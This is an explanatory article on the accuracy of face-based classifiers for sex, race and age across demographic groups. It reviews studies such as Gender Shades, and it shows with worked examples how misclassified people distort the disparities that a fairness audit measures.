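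Training and testing on the same dataset raises a classifier's score, but the gain may not carry over to an auditor's photographs. Krishnan tested several classifiers trained on CelebA, all of which scored about 98 per cent on its test set, on three other collections. Accuracy varied widely between groups defined by race and sex, from 77 to 99 per cent on one collection, from 65 to 98 on another, and from 55 to 94 on the photographs that FairFace's makers had gathered. CelebA shows celebrities, often made up and professionally photographed, and its mix of people is narrower than that of the other collections. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences, but an auditor's photographs are likely to differ from CelebA in both respects.

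Classifiers also differ in how much of the picture they receive. FairFace crops each face before labeling it, whereas Elobaid gave the chat models uncropped images, which can include clothes and hair. Cropping can also cause errors. Lafargue and colleagues found that FairFace sometimes picked out a face in the background and gave it a separate label.

Another problem arises when a dataset has many photographs of each person. A network trained on twenty photographs of an actress may label the twenty-first correctly because it recognises her. A sound test therefore puts all of a person's photographs in either the training set or the test set. CelebA's recommended split does this, and so did Sony and colleagues in the test that produced the 99.9 per cent figure. In each of five rounds, they trained on about 276 people and tested on the remaining 69.

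That result still has two weaknesses. First, although the small classifier was tested on people it had not been trained on, photographs of those people may have been in the large model's training data. The people in AgeDB are well known, and CLIP and similar models learned from captioned images on the web, where a caption might well have included the word "actress". Second, the sample is smaller than the number of photographs suggests, because extra photographs of the same person add little evidence about anybody else. It contains 345 people according to one passage of the paper and 440 according to another. Even if the classifier consistently mislabelled none of 345 people, it could still consistently mislabel as much as about 0.9 per cent of the population they came from.

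Class balance also affects what an accuracy score means. About 58 per cent of the CelebA images in the CLIP test are labelled "not male", so a program that always answered "woman" would score 58 per cent. *Facial Attributes* (2018) tests the rule of always giving the more common answer on all of CelebA's attributes. For "Double Chin", which few of the celebrities have, this rule scored higher than Liu and colleagues' network, even though it ignores the images. It did badly on "Male", so the high scores on that attribute do reflect real skill. But in a set of photographs that is 95 per cent men, always answering "man" would score 95 per cent.

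Finally, many scores leave out the hardest photographs. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues kept only the frontal faces in Adience, 11,299 of its 26,580 images. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, an audit of image generators, replaced every generated image in which its software found no face. Prompts for a fearful person led to the most rejections, because several generators often drew people with their hands over their faces. An auditor usually cannot replace a photograph in which no face is found. If a face detector misses 5 per cent of people and the classifier is right about 97 per cent of the rest, only about 92 per cent of all people receive a correct label.

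### CLIP on whole faces and on eyes

Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues also tested how well CLIP does when it receives only the area around the eyes, which often stays visible when something covers the rest of the face. They tried three versions of CLIP and ten pairs of captions, such as "a photograph of a male/female eye". CLIP turns the photograph into an embedding I and the two captions into embeddings T_man and T_woman, all scaled to the same length. The score is

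s = I · (T_man − T_woman)

The score is positive when the photograph's embedding is closer to the caption for a man than to the caption for a woman, and the zero-shot rule then outputs "man". For the eye region, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the two eyes.

With the ten captions averaged, accuracy on whole faces was 92.17 to 95.54 per cent, depending on the version of CLIP. On the eye region it fell to between 64.59 and 75.57 per cent, and nearly all the loss was among women. CLIP labelled at least 97 per cent of the men correctly but only 34 to 55 per cent of the women. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the captions, and with some captions one version of CLIP labelled fewer than 30 per cent of women correctly.

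Low resolution was not the main reason. When the researchers shrank whole faces to a quarter of their size, CLIP still did better on women than it did on full-size eye regions. The bigger problem was the cut-off at zero. CLIP gave many women's eyes a positive score, only lower than the scores it gave most men's. The researchers therefore used labelled photographs to choose a better cut-off and tested it on other photographs. These are the results for the most accurate version:

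| Image | Cut-off | Women correct (%) | Men correct (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | Zero | 93.71 | 97.55 | 95.54 |
| Whole face | Adjusted | 96.08 | 95.58 | 95.87 |
| Eye region | Zero | 54.86 | 98.80 | 75.57 |
| Eye region | Adjusted | 87.64 | 82.50 | 85.29 |

Moving the cut-off removed most of the imbalance on the eye region but caused more errors on men. Training a classifier on the embeddings raised accuracy only slightly further, to 86.17 per cent. The remaining errors occur because women's and men's scores overlap, so no cut-off can separate them completely.

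An auditor who uses CLIP should therefore label a few hundred photographs of the kind being audited, choose the cut-off on some of them and check the error rates for women and men on the rest. On whole faces, adjusting the cut-off makes little difference to the overall score, but it changes who is mislabelled. With the cut-off at zero, the best version of CLIP mislabelled 6.3 per cent of women and 2.5 per cent of men. After the adjustment, it mislabelled about 4 per cent of each.

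### Which cues classifiers use

The eye-region test also gives rough evidence about which parts of the face reveal sex. Cropping to the eyes removes the hair, jaw, mouth and any beard, but CLIP with an adjusted cut-off still labelled about 85 per cent of people correctly, so eyebrows, skin and eye make-up must carry a good deal of information. The removed parts carry more, since the error rate on whole faces was less than a third as high. The test cannot show which of those parts mattered, because the crop removed them all at once.

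People can also judge the sex of a face without the most obvious cues. In *Sex Discrimination*, by Bruce, Burton and colleagues (1993), volunteers were nearly always right when they saw photographs of faces with the hair concealed and little help from make-up or facial hair. They did considerably worse with laser scans, which kept the three-dimensional shape of the face but lost the eyebrows and skin texture. Shape alone still helped; on average, men have a more prominent brow, nose and chin.

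Software seems to rely on a similar mixture. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) investigated why classifiers made more errors on darker-skinned women, a pattern that the *Gender Shades* audit had found in commercial services. The difference remained when they cropped the hair out of the photographs. They also found that lip and eye make-up strongly pushed a network towards answering "woman".

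In *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) altered the cues directly by generating sets of artificial faces that differed in one attribute while the others stayed roughly constant. They had people check how the faces looked. Hair length, facial hair and age all affected how often classifiers got the sex wrong. This is consistent with the cropping experiment, because hair can influence a classifier's answers without causing it to do worse on one group than on another.

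*Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms* (Chen, Dantcheva and Ross, 2014) tested classifiers on photographs of men made up to look like women and women made up to look like men. The make-up could mislead the classifiers of the time, which were much weaker than today's. But a network trained on CelebA can still learn to use lipstick as a shortcut for predicting sex.

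A classifier may infer sex from the shape of the jaw or from features that depend on choice and custom, such as hair, make-up and beards. When these cues agree, a classifier that relies on any of them will be right. It is most likely to fail when they conflict, as they may for a woman with cropped hair and no make-up or a long-haired man without a beard. Such people may be rare in a benchmark of celebrities but common in the photographs an auditor uses.

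### Race and age are harder

The same software is usually less accurate for race and age than for sex. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested FairFace on real photographs before using it, and found it 97 per cent accurate for sex, 90 per cent for race and 73 per cent for age group. The age figure is an average across three datasets. On one of these, which contains only adults, accuracy was 86 per cent, and most mistakes put a person in a neighbouring age group.

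Accuracy for race depends heavily on which categories are used. FairFace did much worse on Latino and Indian faces than on others, so the researchers merged these with Middle Eastern faces into "Others". They also gave the same task to 19 people, who identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89 to 97 per cent of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. A better classifier might not help much, because faces may not contain enough information to separate these categories.

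Sony and colleagues report a higher figure for race, at best 95.84 per cent accuracy across four categories, but 76 per cent of the people in their data belonged to one category. With embeddings from one model, several of their classifiers scored exactly 76.00 per cent, which is what they would get by choosing that category every time. Doing so would be wrong 24 per cent of the time, and the best classifier was wrong about 4 per cent of the time, a reduction of roughly five-sixths. For sex, on AgeDB, always guessing the larger group would be wrong 46 per cent of the time, and the best classifiers were wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time, a reduction of more than 99 per cent.

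Chat models also often get age wrong. Elobaid counted an answer as correct if it was within five years of the person's age. Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct for 54 per cent of people in one edition of Casual Conversations and 63 per cent in the other. The other three models were correct for between 32 and 53 per cent. Those three did worst on people over 70, with between 8 and 32 per cent correct.

Human labellers also have more difficulty with age than with sex. Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about "Young" seven times as often as about "Male". Age is continuous, so some people will be close to any boundary between age groups, and race has no agreed list of categories. Sex, as these datasets record it, has only two values, and many people dress and groom themselves in ways that signal which one applies. An auditor who gets good results for sex from a classifier should not assume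 that its labels for race or age are nearly as reliable.

### What a high average can hide

In a hypothetical example, an auditor tests a classifier on 6,000 photographs, 5,000 of people under 60 and 1,000 of people aged 60 or over.

| Group | People | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 60 or over | 1,000 | 130 | 87% |
| Everyone | 6,000 | 180 | 97% |

The classifier's overall accuracy is 97 per cent, about the same as FairFace's on CelebA. But it misclassifies older people 13 times as often as everyone else, so they account for 72 per cent of the errors despite being only a sixth of the people. The same classifier's overall accuracy would fall to 93 per cent if half the people in the auditor's own photographs were older, and to about 87 per cent if nearly all of them were.

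A classifier's overall score doesn't show how its accuracy varies with age, and a breakdown by age is informative only if each group has enough people. If a test includes only 100 older people and the classifier gets 13 of them wrong, the true error rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 21 per cent.

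## Whose sex is misclassified

An attribute classifier's error rate usually varies with a person's skin colour, race, age and gender identity, and with conditions such as lighting.

### Gender Shades and the re-audit

The best-known evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which in 2017 tested the gender labels of three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. Existing test collections contained too few darker-skinned women to reveal much about them. They made up 7 per cent of the people in Adience and 4 per cent in a US government benchmark. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women members, and skin colour varies widely across them.

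Three annotators labelled each person's skin on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale used by dermatologists, and a dermatologist made the final decision. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The annotators labelled sex from the person's name and title as well as the photograph. The table gives the percentage of people in each group whose sex each service mislabelled.

| Group | People (approx.) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
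|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

(The paper defines these figures as shares of the people who received each label, but its numbers are consistent only if they are shares of each group.)

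A breakdown by only sex or only skin type would have understated the problem. Microsoft's service mislabelled 10.7 per cent of women and 12.9 per cent of darker-skinned people, but 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women.

Nearly all the darker-skinned people were African and most of the lighter-skinned people were Nordic, so differences between the parliaments' photographs could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were consistent and sharp. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women in that set and nobody else. This is good evidence that the photographs do not explain all the errors, although the set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

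In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. By then all three original companies had released new versions of their systems.

| Service | Darker-skinned women mislabelled, 2017 (%) | August 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
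| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. The companies disclosed little about what they had changed. IBM and Microsoft stressed the importance of training data, which suggests that they had added more varied faces. They may also have tuned their services to these particular portraits, since anyone could rebuild the collection from the published description.

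IBM replicated the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, rather than 17 per cent. It counted only labels that its service gave a confidence score above 99 per cent. An auditor who discards uncertain labels can lower the error rate in the same way, but may also remove the people of most interest. In 2017, for example, IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women.

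These results are for old products, and IBM left the market in 2020. They show how large a difference an average could hide, but not how today's services perform.

### Race and age in a recent test

Women are not always misclassified more often than men. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, trained a small network on UTKFace, a public collection of faces of many ages, and measured how often it labelled women and men correctly.

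| Group | Women correct (%) | Men correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 55.0 | 92.5 |
| White | 83.0 | 80.1 |
| East Asian | 88.2 | 70.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 86.5 | 65.0 |
| Aged 3 to 9 | 85.0 | 65.0 |
| Aged 60 to 69 | 68.0 | 93.5 |

The network was much less accurate than the classifiers that auditors normally use, partly because the researchers trained only its final layers. The direction of its errors is more informative than their number. The network labelled too many Black people and older people as men, and too many children and East Asian people as women.

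The cut-off between "man" and "woman" seems to be part of the problem. Averaged over the two sexes, the network's accuracy was 74 per cent for Black people and 79 per cent for East Asian people, a much smaller gap than for women alone, where it was 55 and 88 per cent. A cut-off that works for one group may be in the wrong place for another, as it was when CLIP labelled women's eyes. Face++ had a similar imbalance in 2017, when it mislabelled a third of darker-skinned women and almost no darker-skinned men.

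### Transgender and non-binary people

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested commercial services on photographs of people who had stated their own gender. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags, and kept only clear images of a single, mostly visible face. They used the poster's hashtag as the reference label, counting #transwoman as female and #transman as male.

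| Hashtag | Amazon (%) | Clarifai (%) | IBM (%) | Microsoft (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |

On average, the services labelled about 30 per cent of the photographs under #transman as women, compared with 2 per cent of those under #man. The rates for transgender people are uncertain by up to about five points either way, too little to explain the difference. But people who post under #transman are not a random sample of trans men, many of whom may use #man instead.

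The remaining 1,050 photographs carried the hashtag #nonbinary, #genderqueer or #agender. Scheuerman and colleagues put the services' accuracy on them at 0 per cent. This result was certain without a test, because the services' only labels were "male" and "female", neither of which can match these hashtags.

A binary classifier can still be right about how a transgender or non-binary person looks to other people. The study cannot show how many of the trans men whom the services labelled as women looked like women to most observers, because nobody rated the faces for perceived gender. An audit of discrimination based on appearance would need those ratings.

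A confidence score does not solve the problem. Clarifai's service gave one young woman, photographed next to a statue, a score of 0.500002 for female. A score so close to 0.5 indicates that the classifier could not distinguish between female and male in that picture, not that the person is non-binary. Services can also disagree. IBM's labelled a photograph of a man in drag as female, while Microsoft's labelled it as male.

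### "Unhappy" women from an image generator

Some of the lowest accuracies on record come from computer-generated faces. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Each prompt asked for a front photograph of an Asian, Black or White man or woman, and most included an adjective such as "happy", "unhappy", "attractive" or "unintelligent". They cropped the pictures to the face and ran three open-source classifiers on them: InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace.

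InsightFace labelled only 12.3 per cent of the "unhappy" women generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 as women, and 49.2 per cent of the "unattractive" ones. Among "unhappy" Black women, it labelled only 1.0 per cent as women, or two faces out of 200. DeepFace labelled 9.7 per cent of all the "unhappy" women as women, although it had scored 92.55 per cent on CelebA. Both libraries did far better on men. Whatever the adjective, DeepFace labelled at least 98.5 per cent of them correctly and InsightFace at least 72.5 per cent.

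The reference label in this study was the sex named in the prompt, and nobody checked whether the generated face matched it. If the prompt was for an unhappy woman but the generated face looked like a man's, a classifier that labeled it "man" would have been scored as wrong. The low figures could therefore be due to errors in the generator, the classifier or both.

FairFace's results suggest that most of the errors came from the classifiers rather than the generator. FairFace labelled at least 88.7 per cent of the "unhappy" women from Stable Diffusion 3.5 as women, so it disagreed with InsightFace about at least three-quarters of them. It also labelled nearly all the generated men as men, so it was not simply labelling every face as a woman. But FairFace is itself a classifier, and the generator may have failed to depict a woman in some of the images that FairFace labelled as men. Asking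 people to label a few hundred of these faces would show how many.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to real photographs. Doh and colleagues describe the "unhappy" faces as the most caricatured in the set. Besides looking sad, the women generated by version 3.5 looked older and less groomed, and wore no make-up. Real women who are merely not smiling would probably be easier to label. Even so, an auditor of a smile detector should check whether the sex classifier's errors depend on smiling.

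### Searching for weak groups

An auditor who compares only familiar groups, such as Black women and white women, can miss a weakness that appears under particular conditions. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, propose a systematic search. They measure a classifier's accuracy in each demographic group, then under each image condition, and then in combinations of the two. One such group might be Indian people in their sixties, without glasses, in dim and blurred photographs. For each group g, they calculate

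gap = accuracy for everyone − accuracy for group g

They exclude groups with too few images and rank the rest. For two of their three datasets they measured brightness and sharpness from the pixels and divided each into low, medium and high. For CelebA they used existing labels such as "Blurry" and "Eyeglasses". These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network that they trained to classify sex:

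| Dataset | Everyone (%) | Worst single condition (%) | Worst combination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.3 | 86.6 (high brightness) | 65.9 |
| FairFace | 92.8 | 83.4 (low sharpness) | 71.7 |
| CelebA | 98.9 | 89.3 (blurry) | 91.4 |

A newer type of network had the same problem. Its accuracy on the worst combination was about 8 to 22 points lower than its overall accuracy.

The search probably exaggerates how bad the worst group is. Aslam and colleagues do not give their minimum group size, but 29 correct labels out of 44 would produce the 65.9 per cent figure, and the other worst-group figures also fit groups of a few dozen images. With 44 images, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 51 to 78 per cent.

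Picking the worst of many small groups also makes differences in accuracy look larger than they are. If a classifier were 92 per cent accurate for each of 100 groups of 40 people, the worst group would typically score about 80 per cent by chance alone. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the 26-point gap on UTKFace, but probably not all of it. An auditor can correct for this by using half the photographs to find the weak groups and the other half to measure their accuracy.

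The CelebA row shows the opposite risk, that a group too small to measure may still have a high error rate. If the blurry images were divided into groups, at least one group would have to score 89.3 per cent or less, yet the worst reported combination scored 91.4. Either the combinations did not include blur or the minimum group size excluded the weakest ones.

### Why the errors are uneven

Training data is the most common explanation, and the re-audit supports it. Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women fell by more than 90% on the same portraits, so they must have contained enough information to label nearly all of the women correctly. Unless the company tuned its service to the portraits, the original errors came mainly from what the classifier had learned.

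Training data may not be the only cause. Krishnan cites an earlier study with two colleagues in which the network's design also affected how uneven the errors were. The three researchers attributed the high error rate for Black women to a similarity in face shape between Black women and Black men. That explanation is hard to separate from the one about training data, because a network trained on few Black faces may never learn how Black women's faces differ from Black men's.

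Lighting is another possible cause. Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings often suit lighter skin, so a darker face can lose detail. Their South African check and the re-audit are both evidence against lighting as the main cause in their portraits, which were taken in good conditions. It could matter more in everyday photographs. Aslam and colleagues found that image quality affects accuracy, although on UTKFace accuracy was lowest at high brightness, not low brightness.

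Hair can change a classifier's answer for one person, but the evidence that it explains differences between groups is mixed. Muthukumar and colleagues still found more errors on darker-skinned women after cropping out the hair. Krishnan, however, lists hair length among the suggested causes of these differences, citing a separate 2019 paper by Muthukumar and the study by Balakrishnan and colleagues.

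Make-up can also affect labels, but not always in the expected direction. Scheuerman and colleagues report that Microsoft's image-labelling feature tagged a photograph of a trans man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick as "woman", and one of a blonde trans woman in bright pink lipstick as "boy".

The evidence on expression comes mainly from the generated faces. On images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, InsightFace labelled 84.8 per cent of "happy" women correctly and 28.5 per cent of "unhappy" ones. Women smile more than men in many collections of photographs, so a classifier could learn to treat a smile as a sign of a woman. But InsightFace also labelled only 32.8 per cent of "unintelligent" women correctly, and that prompt did not ask for any expression. Age, grooming or some other feature probably contributed. A better test would use photographs of the same women smiling and not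 smiling.

### What rebalancing achieves

If unrepresentative training data causes the errors, adding more faces from the weak groups should reduce them. Bahiru and colleagues tried this by combining FairFace, UTKFace and other collections into a new dataset, BalancedFace, which they designed to represent 189 combinations of age, race and sex more evenly. They trained the same network on FairFace and on BalancedFace:

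| Group | Correct after training on FairFace (%) | Correct after training on BalancedFace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 65.0 | 72.1 |
| White women | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| East Asian women | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Black men | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| East Asian men | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| Women aged 60 to 69 | 57.9 | 63.2 |

The gap in accuracy between the racial groups of women classified best and worst fell from 19.5 points to 8.9. Most of the narrowing came from better results for Black women, but some came from worse results for East Asian women. Overall accuracy also fell slightly. The comparison is weak, however, because the researchers appear to have tested each network on photographs from its own dataset, so some of the change could be due to different test faces.

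Aslam and colleagues tested six remedies and repeated their search after each one. Some showed the network more examples from rare groups, some gave errors in those groups more weight, and some altered the brightness and sharpness of the training images. The results varied by dataset and network. With ResNet-50, balanced sampling raised accuracy in the worst group on UTKFace from 65.9 to 69.1 per cent but made no difference to the worst group on FairFace. Combining balanced sampling with extra weight for rare groups helped the newer network on CelebA but hurt ResNet-50.

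A smaller gap can also be misleading. The Group DRO method repeatedly gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. It reduced ResNet-50's gap on UTKFace from 26.4 to 16.7 points, but nearly a third of that reduction came from a fall in overall accuracy. Giving errors in rare groups a fixed extra weight produced a slightly larger gap (18.5 points) but better accuracy overall and in the worst group.

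Many of these changes amount to one or two images in a group of a few dozen, which is too few to show which remedy is best. The group with the highest error rate may also change after a remedy. Rebalancing can make errors less uneven across groups, but an auditor still has to measure the differences that remain.

### The error rate an audit needs

Suppose an auditor had used Face++ in 2017 to infer people's sex, then compared how well a smile detector worked for darker-skinned women and men. Face++ had an overall error rate of 10 per cent on the parliamentary portraits, but at its error rates for darker-skinned people, it would have labelled about 93 of 271 women as men and 2 of 318 men as women. Nearly a quarter of the people labelled "men" would have been women. Among lighter-skinned people, it would have mislabelled about 18 of 296 women and 3 of 385 men.

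The auditor needs separate error rates for women and men, measured within the group under study and on similar photographs, because the overall figure does not describe either audit. One way to get these rates is to obtain reliable reference labels for a reasonably large random sample from that group. The sample also has to match the comparison, so if the audit concerns people who are not smiling, the auditor needs the classifier's error rates for them.

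## How misclassified people distort a measured disparity

An auditor whose sex classifier is 97 per cent accurate might conclude that the measured gap is about right, because only about 3 per cent of people end up in the wrong group.

A classifier with 97 per cent accuracy overall may do much worse on the people in a particular audit, as it did on darker-skinned women. Even if exactly 3 per cent of women and 3 per cent of men are in the wrong group, they can distort the measured gap, because a gap is often a small difference between two large numbers. If a smile detector finds the smiles of 4,000 out of 5,000 smiling women and 3,500 out of 5,000 smiling men, the gap is 500 people. A 3 per cent error rate puts 300 people in the wrong group, which is a lot compared with 500. How much they distort the gap depends on whether the smile detector tends to succeed or fail on them.

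### Independent errors shrink the gap

In the simplest case, the detector does as well on mislabelled people as on others of the same sex. If it finds 80 per cent of all smiling women, it also finds 80 per cent of the smiling women whom the classifier labelled as men. The classifier's errors are then independent, meaning that within each true group they are unrelated to the audited model's output.

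This audit tests equal opportunity, so only smiling people count. Let p_W be the share of smiling women whom the detector finds, and p_M the share of smiling men. Let a be the share of men among the smiling people labelled "woman", and b the share of women among those labelled "man". Each labelled group is a mixture, and its rate is a weighted average of the two true rates:

measured rate for "women" = (1 − a) × p_W + a × p_M

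measured rate for "men" = b × p_W + (1 − b) × p_M

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × (p_W − p_M) = (1 − a − b) × true gap

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves this for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. For demographic parity, a and b are shares of everyone in each labelled group, smiling or not.

If a + b is less than 1, the measured gap is smaller than the true one but has the same sign, and a true gap of zero measures as zero. a + b is less than 1 when the classifier beats chance, meaning that women make up a larger share of the people it labels "woman" than of those it labels "man". If a + b equals 1, both labelled groups contain the same mix of women and men, so the measured gap is zero. If a + b is more than 1, the measured gap has the wrong sign, and Lamy and colleagues point out that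 swapping the two labels fixes this.

Because a and b are shares of the labelled groups, the gap shrinks more when one sex is rare. In the earlier example of 100 women and 1,900 men, 28 per cent of the people labelled as women were men. If all 2,000 people were smiling, an auditor would measure a true gap of 10 points as 7.1. Uneven error rates have a similar effect. With Face++'s 2017 error rates, the auditor would measure a true gap of 10 points as 7.6 among the darker-skinned parliamentarians and 9.4 among the lighter-skinned ones, and could wrongly conclude that the detector's gap between women and men was smaller in the darker-skinned group.

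Awasthi and colleagues describe a case in which independence is plausible. They trained one model to predict from a footballer's age and skill rating whether the player earned more than the median wage, and another to infer from the player's name whether they were English or German. Among players of the same nationality and wage, names should be almost unrelated to age or skill. The name classifier was wrong about a quarter of the time. The true gap averaged 14 points, and the gap measured with inferred nationality was off by 8.3 points on average. This roughly matches the formula, which predicts an error of 7 points if a quarter of each labelled group is misclassified.

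### Ten thousand smiling faces

Half of the 10,000 smiling faces in the earlier example are women's. The detector finds 80 per cent of the women and 70 per cent of the men, so the true gap is 10 points. The sex classifier mislabels 150 women and 150 men, so it is 97 per cent accurate and each labelled group still has 5,000 people. The table shows how the measured gap changes with the number of mislabelled people the detector finds.

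| Mislabelled people found by the detector | Found among labelled women | Found among labelled men | Measured gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labelling errors | 4,000 | 3,500 | 10.0 |
| 120 of 150 women, 105 of 150 men (independent errors) | 3,985 | 3,515 | 9.4 |
| 90 women, 120 men | 4,030 | 3,470 | 11.2 |
| No women, all 150 men | 4,150 | 3,350 | 16.0 |
| All 150 women, no men | 3,850 | 3,650 | 4.0 |

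In the 16-point case, the detector missed all 150 women whom the classifier labelled as men and detected all 150 men labelled as women. The women's group therefore keeps its 4,000 successes and gains 150 more, which makes 4,150 out of 5,000, or 83 per cent. The men's group loses 150 successes and gains 150 failures, so its rate falls to 67 per cent. Each rate is off by 3 points, but in opposite directions, so the gap is off by 6.

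In general, if the detector finds x of the mislabelled women and y of the mislabelled men,

measured gap = 10 + (y − x) / 25 points

The measured gap is therefore exactly right whenever x and y are equal. Dependent errors don't always distort an audit, and moderate dependence, as in the 11.2-point row, distorts it only moderately. The extreme rows require every error to line up with the detector's output, which is unlikely in practice.

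The same errors can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose the detector finds 75 per cent of both women and men, or 3,750 of each. If it misses all the women mislabelled as men and finds all the men mislabelled as women, the audit counts 3,900 successes among labelled women and 3,600 among labelled men, a gap of 6 points in women's favour. If it does the opposite, the gap is 6 points in men's favour. Any true gap of less than 6 points could therefore appear with the wrong sign.

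With these error rates, an auditor who measures a gap of 10 points can conclude only that the true gap is between 4 and 16. Increasing the sample from 10,000 faces to a million would cut the usual margin of sampling error from about 1.7 points either way to about 0.2, but the uncertainty from mislabelling would still be 6 points either way. Awasthi and colleagues prove more generally that no attribute classifier can guarantee a useful estimate unless the auditor has some examples where both the true outcome and the true group are known. Without such examples, a gap of zero and a gap of 100 points can produce identical data.

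Zhu and colleagues advise auditors to trust a gap based on inferred labels only if the classifier is accurate and the true gap is small. That advice follows from the formula for independent errors, in which the distortion is proportional to the true gap. If the errors are dependent, a small true gap does not guarantee a small distortion, and a true gap of zero can be measured as 6 points. Zhu and colleagues' general bound includes a separate term for dependence that does not shrink with the gap.

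### When the same feature drives both models

Lending audits show how errors become dependent. American lenders often don't know applicants' race, so auditors infer it from where people live. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes two hypothetical neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood finds that the lender approved all of A and none of B, a gap of 100 points.

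The auditor guesses correctly for 70 per cent of people. If the errors were independent of the lender's decisions, the measured gap would shrink to 16 points. It grows instead because the neighbourhood determines both the guess and the decision, so the lender approves every member of B whom the auditor mislabels. In another example, the lender slightly favours B within each neighbourhood, and the auditor measures a true gap of 10 points as 46.

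Chen and colleagues found the same direction of error in real data, about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had stated their race. Inferring race from the applicant's census tract, a small area of a county, underestimated approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants and so overstated their gap with white applicants. Raising the confidence required to assign a race from 50 to 90 per cent increased the share of applicants left out of the audit from 6.5 to 63 per cent, and the overstatement tended to grow. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used a related method, based on surnames and addresses, to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics objected that such methods exaggerate disparities.

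Dependence can also hide a gap. Zhu and colleagues inferred race from last names in COMPAS, a set of records on American criminal defendants, and measured gaps of about 2 points for models whose true gaps were more than 10 points. Last names are a weak guide to race, so ordinary shrinkage may explain much of this. But random forests also looked fairer than decision trees under the inferred labels, when the decision trees were actually fairer.

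### Why independence is doubtful for faces

In an audit of a smile detector, the detector and the sex classifier usually receive the same photograph, so anything in it that affects both, such as make-up, pose or lighting, can make their errors correlated.

Make-up probably affects some smile detectors. The detector in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* missed 4.2 per cent of the smiling people in CelebA who wore lipstick and 11.3 per cent of those who did not. But nearly all the people with lipstick are women, and the detector also missed fewer smiling women (5.0 per cent) than smiling men (11.2 per cent), so this comparison can't separate the effect of lipstick from that of sex. The study's edited faces are better evidence. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021), the detector became more likely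 to output "smiling" when the researchers added make-up or lipstick or removed a beard. Adding make-up sometimes changed the hair too, so that effect may not come from make-up alone. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) found that another smile classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks, and blusher can redden cheeks.

Some sex classifiers use the same cues. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the changes that turned a classifier's output to "male" included removing make-up, lipstick and wavy hair. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) tested a classifier on a few photographs of people with and without eye make-up. Make-up on men always lowered the classifier's confidence that they were male, sometimes enough to change the label.

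A smiling woman without make-up is more likely than other women to be labelled as a man, and the detector is more likely to miss her smile. A clean-shaven man in make-up is more likely than other men to be labelled as a woman, and the detector is more likely to find his smile. Together, these results suggest that both kinds of labelling error might raise the measured detection rate for women and lower it for men. An audit would then overstate the gap if the detector really does better on women, as in the 11.2-point row of the table, and understate or even reverse it if the detector really does better on men.

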